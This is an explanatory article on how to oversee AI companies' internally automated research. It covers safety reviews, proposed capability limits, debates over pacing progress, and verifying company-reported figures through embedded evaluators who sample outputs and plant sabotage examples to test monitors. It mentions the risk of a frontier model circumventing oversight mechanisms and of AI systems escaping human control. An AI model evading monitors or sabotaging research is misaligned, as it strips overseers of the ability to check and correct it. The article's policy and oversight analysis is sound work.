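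The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they excluded internal deployment, where agents carry out much of a company's research. Even a perfect safety case for training would not cover most of that work.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The company acknowledged that this slows its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear how often it does.

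In a newer proposal, reported by InfoCom on 1 December, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

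### Whether pace matters if every check works

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

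Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in September. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If companies reliably wait when their own checks find a problem, a general slowdown would also delay safe work. President Trump rejected a slowdown more broadly, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

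Perfect oversight inside a laboratory would remove one of the main reasons for slowing down, but it wouldn't give the outside world more time to prepare. Suppose hospitals need 90 days to protect their systems after a new model makes a new kind of attack possible. They would be exposed half the time if such models arrived every 180 days, and all the time if they arrived every 90 days, even when every research agent followed its instructions.

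AI could also speed up the defences. If it cut the hospitals' repair time to 30 days, then at the faster rate they would be exposed only a third of the time. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that forecasts attacks. If forecasting is easier to automate than developing dangerous capabilities, faster research brings stronger defences at each level of danger. Whether faster research is harmful here depends on which kind of work speeds up more and how quickly people outside the laboratory can use the results.

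The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also warns in its August report on the staff letter that a company whose internal models are much better than those it releases to the public could gain great economic or political power. Good oversight by that company's leaders wouldn't protect anyone from the leaders themselves. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

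Slowing down has drawbacks unrelated to competition. IFP warns that a slowdown could delay economic growth and new treatments for diseases. It also finds that the staff letter doesn't justify its claims in detail, and that fully automating AI research might only maintain the present rate of progress. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled makes faster progress more plausible, but doesn't show how much of it society can absorb.

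IFP therefore proposes pacing only the research activities that cross a threshold of severe risk. Companies would move people and computing power from those activities to making automated research safer or using existing AI more widely. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. This partly answers the objection about lost benefits, but regulators would still have to choose the threshold and find out when a company's research had crossed it.

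### Who verifies the figures

Companies would collect most of the metrics themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. A company that wants to keep training also has a reason to report that its checks are working.

Embedded evaluators could test such claims with samples of their own. Suppose a laboratory reports serious faults in 2% of its agents' work. If an evaluator examines 300 outputs chosen at random and finds serious faults in 15, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%, so the laboratory has missed many faults. The evaluator needs access to the complete set of outputs, because a laboratory could lower the measured rate by choosing the 300 itself. A random sample could easily miss rare sabotage, so the evaluator would have to plant examples to test how well the monitors catch it.

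ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. This access remains voluntary, and a company can still restrict what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's study. Evaluators should at least be free to state which figures they could not confirm.

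California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Internal use matters because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it. But a company can describe its approach without showing that its monitors catch anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to released models, and to internal use only "in some cases".

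IFP wants Congress to add requirements for managing the risks of automated research, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Staff may know about informal exceptions and hurried approvals that no metric records, so protecting whistleblowers could help them reveal failures that an evaluator's sample misses.

Common standards would also need measurements that are comparable across companies. OpenAI proposes basing its capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027. That body could start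 by agreeing on a test that outside evaluators can run themselves.
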